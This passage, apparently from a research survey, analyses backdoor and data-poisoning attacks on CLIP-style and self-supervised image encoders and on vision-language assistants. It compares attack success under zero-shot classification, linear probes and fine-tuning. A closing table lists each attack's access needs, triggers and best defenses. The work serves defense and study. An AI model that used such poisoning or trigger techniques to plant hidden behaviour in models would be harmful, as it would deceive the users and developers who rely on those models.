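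Suppose, for example, that embeddings have three numbers, and the third separates captions but is always zero for ordinary photographs. The caption "dog" lies at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "bus" at (0, 0.8, −0.6). A probe trained on ordinary photographs learns the weights (1, 0, 0) for dog and (0, 1, 0) for bus. The third weight is zero in both cases because the third number never varies in the probe's training data.

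| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "bus" | Probe score, dog | Probe score, bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog with trigger | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0 |

Zero-shot classification labels the dog picture with the trigger a bus, but the probe still labels it a dog, because the trigger shifts the picture's embedding in a direction that affects how it matches captions but doesn't affect the probe's output. A probe trained on real photographs would be more sensitive to such a shift, because their embeddings vary at least slightly in every direction.

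The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed, but some results support it. Kong and colleagues plotted embeddings from a model with the BadCLIP backdoor and found triggered pictures on the target's side of the decision boundary but well away from real pictures of the target. BadCLIP's trigger, which its designers optimised towards photographs as well as captions, also worked far better against the probe than an ordinary patch did. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) found that attacks succeeded most often when the class descriptions used the standard template. That fits the hypothesis, but almost any explanation would allow wording to have some effect.

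Other results count against it. Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks also pull a picture towards captions, yet the probe misread the chosen picture whenever zero-shot classification did. BadEncoder moves triggered pictures towards a photograph, so a probe should be vulnerable, but the rate in the table is 1.38%. In Jia and colleagues' own tests of BadEncoder on CLIP, the rate was at least 99.3% with trained classifiers. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), which describes another attack on the image encoder, reports 100% on a dataset of everyday objects, both for zero-shot classification and for a small network trained on the embeddings. The low rate in the table may therefore come from how Liang, Jing and colleagues reproduced BadEncoder.

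Xiang and colleagues' audit found no difference between zero-shot and probe classification, with three attacks succeeding nearly 100% of the time in both. Their models classified about 98% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, which suggests that the team had fine-tuned the models on that dataset. Fine-tuning could move the embeddings of real photographs of the target towards the same captions as the triggered pictures, and the probe would then learn to use that direction. A more direct test would be to poison several CLIP models with modality gaps of different sizes and see whether the difference between zero-shot and probe results changes with the gap.

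A probe can also fail without giving the attacker's label. On house-number digits, where "banana" isn't an option, the ordinary patch raised the probe's error rate from about 41% to 87%, and the probe gave 62% of triggered pictures the same label. Someone who checks only for the attacker's original target would miss this.

### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

Li and colleagues tested whether CTRL, the faint colour pattern, survives when a user retrains the whole network instead of freezing the encoder. They used a SimCLR encoder and CIFAR-10.

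| Strength of trigger at test time | Encoder frozen | Whole model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| Twice as strong | 86.3% | 71.7% |

Fine-tuning the whole model raised clean accuracy from about 81% to 84.5% but left most of the backdoor in place. It mainly reduced what the attacker gained by doubling the trigger's strength, from 19 percentage points to less than 7. The user's data and the encoder's training data came from the same dataset, so these rates may not hold for a very different task.

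Changing the classes reduces the attacker's control over which class the model predicts more than it reduces the trigger's ability to cause errors. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-100 and a classifier on CIFAR-10, and the trigger reduced the classifier's accuracy from 55.7% to 20.5%. When the attacker's target was "truck" and the new task had no such class, triggered pictures tended to be classified as buses, pickup trucks or trains.

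### The cases compared

The table lists what the attacker needed in the main experiments and which later uses of the model were affected in them. The last column gives the defense with the best published evidence, though few studies compare defenses under the same conditions.

| Case | Attacker | Access needed | Trigger | Affected uses | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Data poisoner | 300 captioned pictures among 3 million | Patch | Zero-shot classification; linear probes less reliably | Find isolated pairs by density ratio, then retrain |
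| Birthday-cake backdoor | None (accidental) | None | Pattern recovered from repeated pictures | Zero-shot classification with the cake caption | Find the repeated pairs by density ratio |
| Saha and colleagues | Data poisoner | About 650 pictures among 127,000 | Patch | Linear probes; fine-tuned models to a lesser extent | PatchSearch with *i*-CutMix |
| Li and colleagues (CTRL) | Data poisoner | 500 pictures among 50,000 | Faint colour pattern | Classifiers on frozen or fine-tuned encoders | Remove dense clusters and retrain, or train with blur |
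| Jia and colleagues (BadEncoder) | Malicious supplier | Encoder weights, unlabelled pictures, a photograph of the target | White square | Trained classifiers and zero-shot classification | Scan with DECREE and reject the encoder |
| Liang, Zhu and colleagues (BadCLIP) | Malicious supplier | CLIP's weights and 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned | Optimised patch | Zero-shot classification, linear probes, search by picture | InverTune |
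| Bai and colleagues | Malicious prompt provider | Unchanged CLIP and a few labelled pictures per class | Faint noise | Classification and search with the delivered prompt network | CLIP-Inspector, or discard the network |
| Yao and colleagues | Data poisoner | 100 captions among a million pairs | Word or sentence | Text search | SafeCLIP, which only partly works |
| Xiang and colleagues (BadTextTower) | Malicious supplier | Text encoder's weights | Nonsense word | Text search, reranking, selection | None tested; the official text encoder avoids it |
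| Walmer and colleagues | Malicious supplier | Training of the question-answering network | Patch and word together | Answers from that network | TIJO, to detect it |
| Liu and Zhang (BadVision) | Malicious supplier | Encoder weights and 5,000 pictures | Faint pattern | Assistants that use the encoder | None established; DECREE and clean fine-tuning failed |
| Lyu and colleagues (TrojVLM) | Malicious supplier | Training of the connecting layer | Patch | Captions and answers from that assistant | Reset the layer's most sensitive channels |
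| Xu and colleagues (*Shadowcast*) | Data poisoner | 50 captioned pictures added to 3,500 | None | Answers about one subject | None established |
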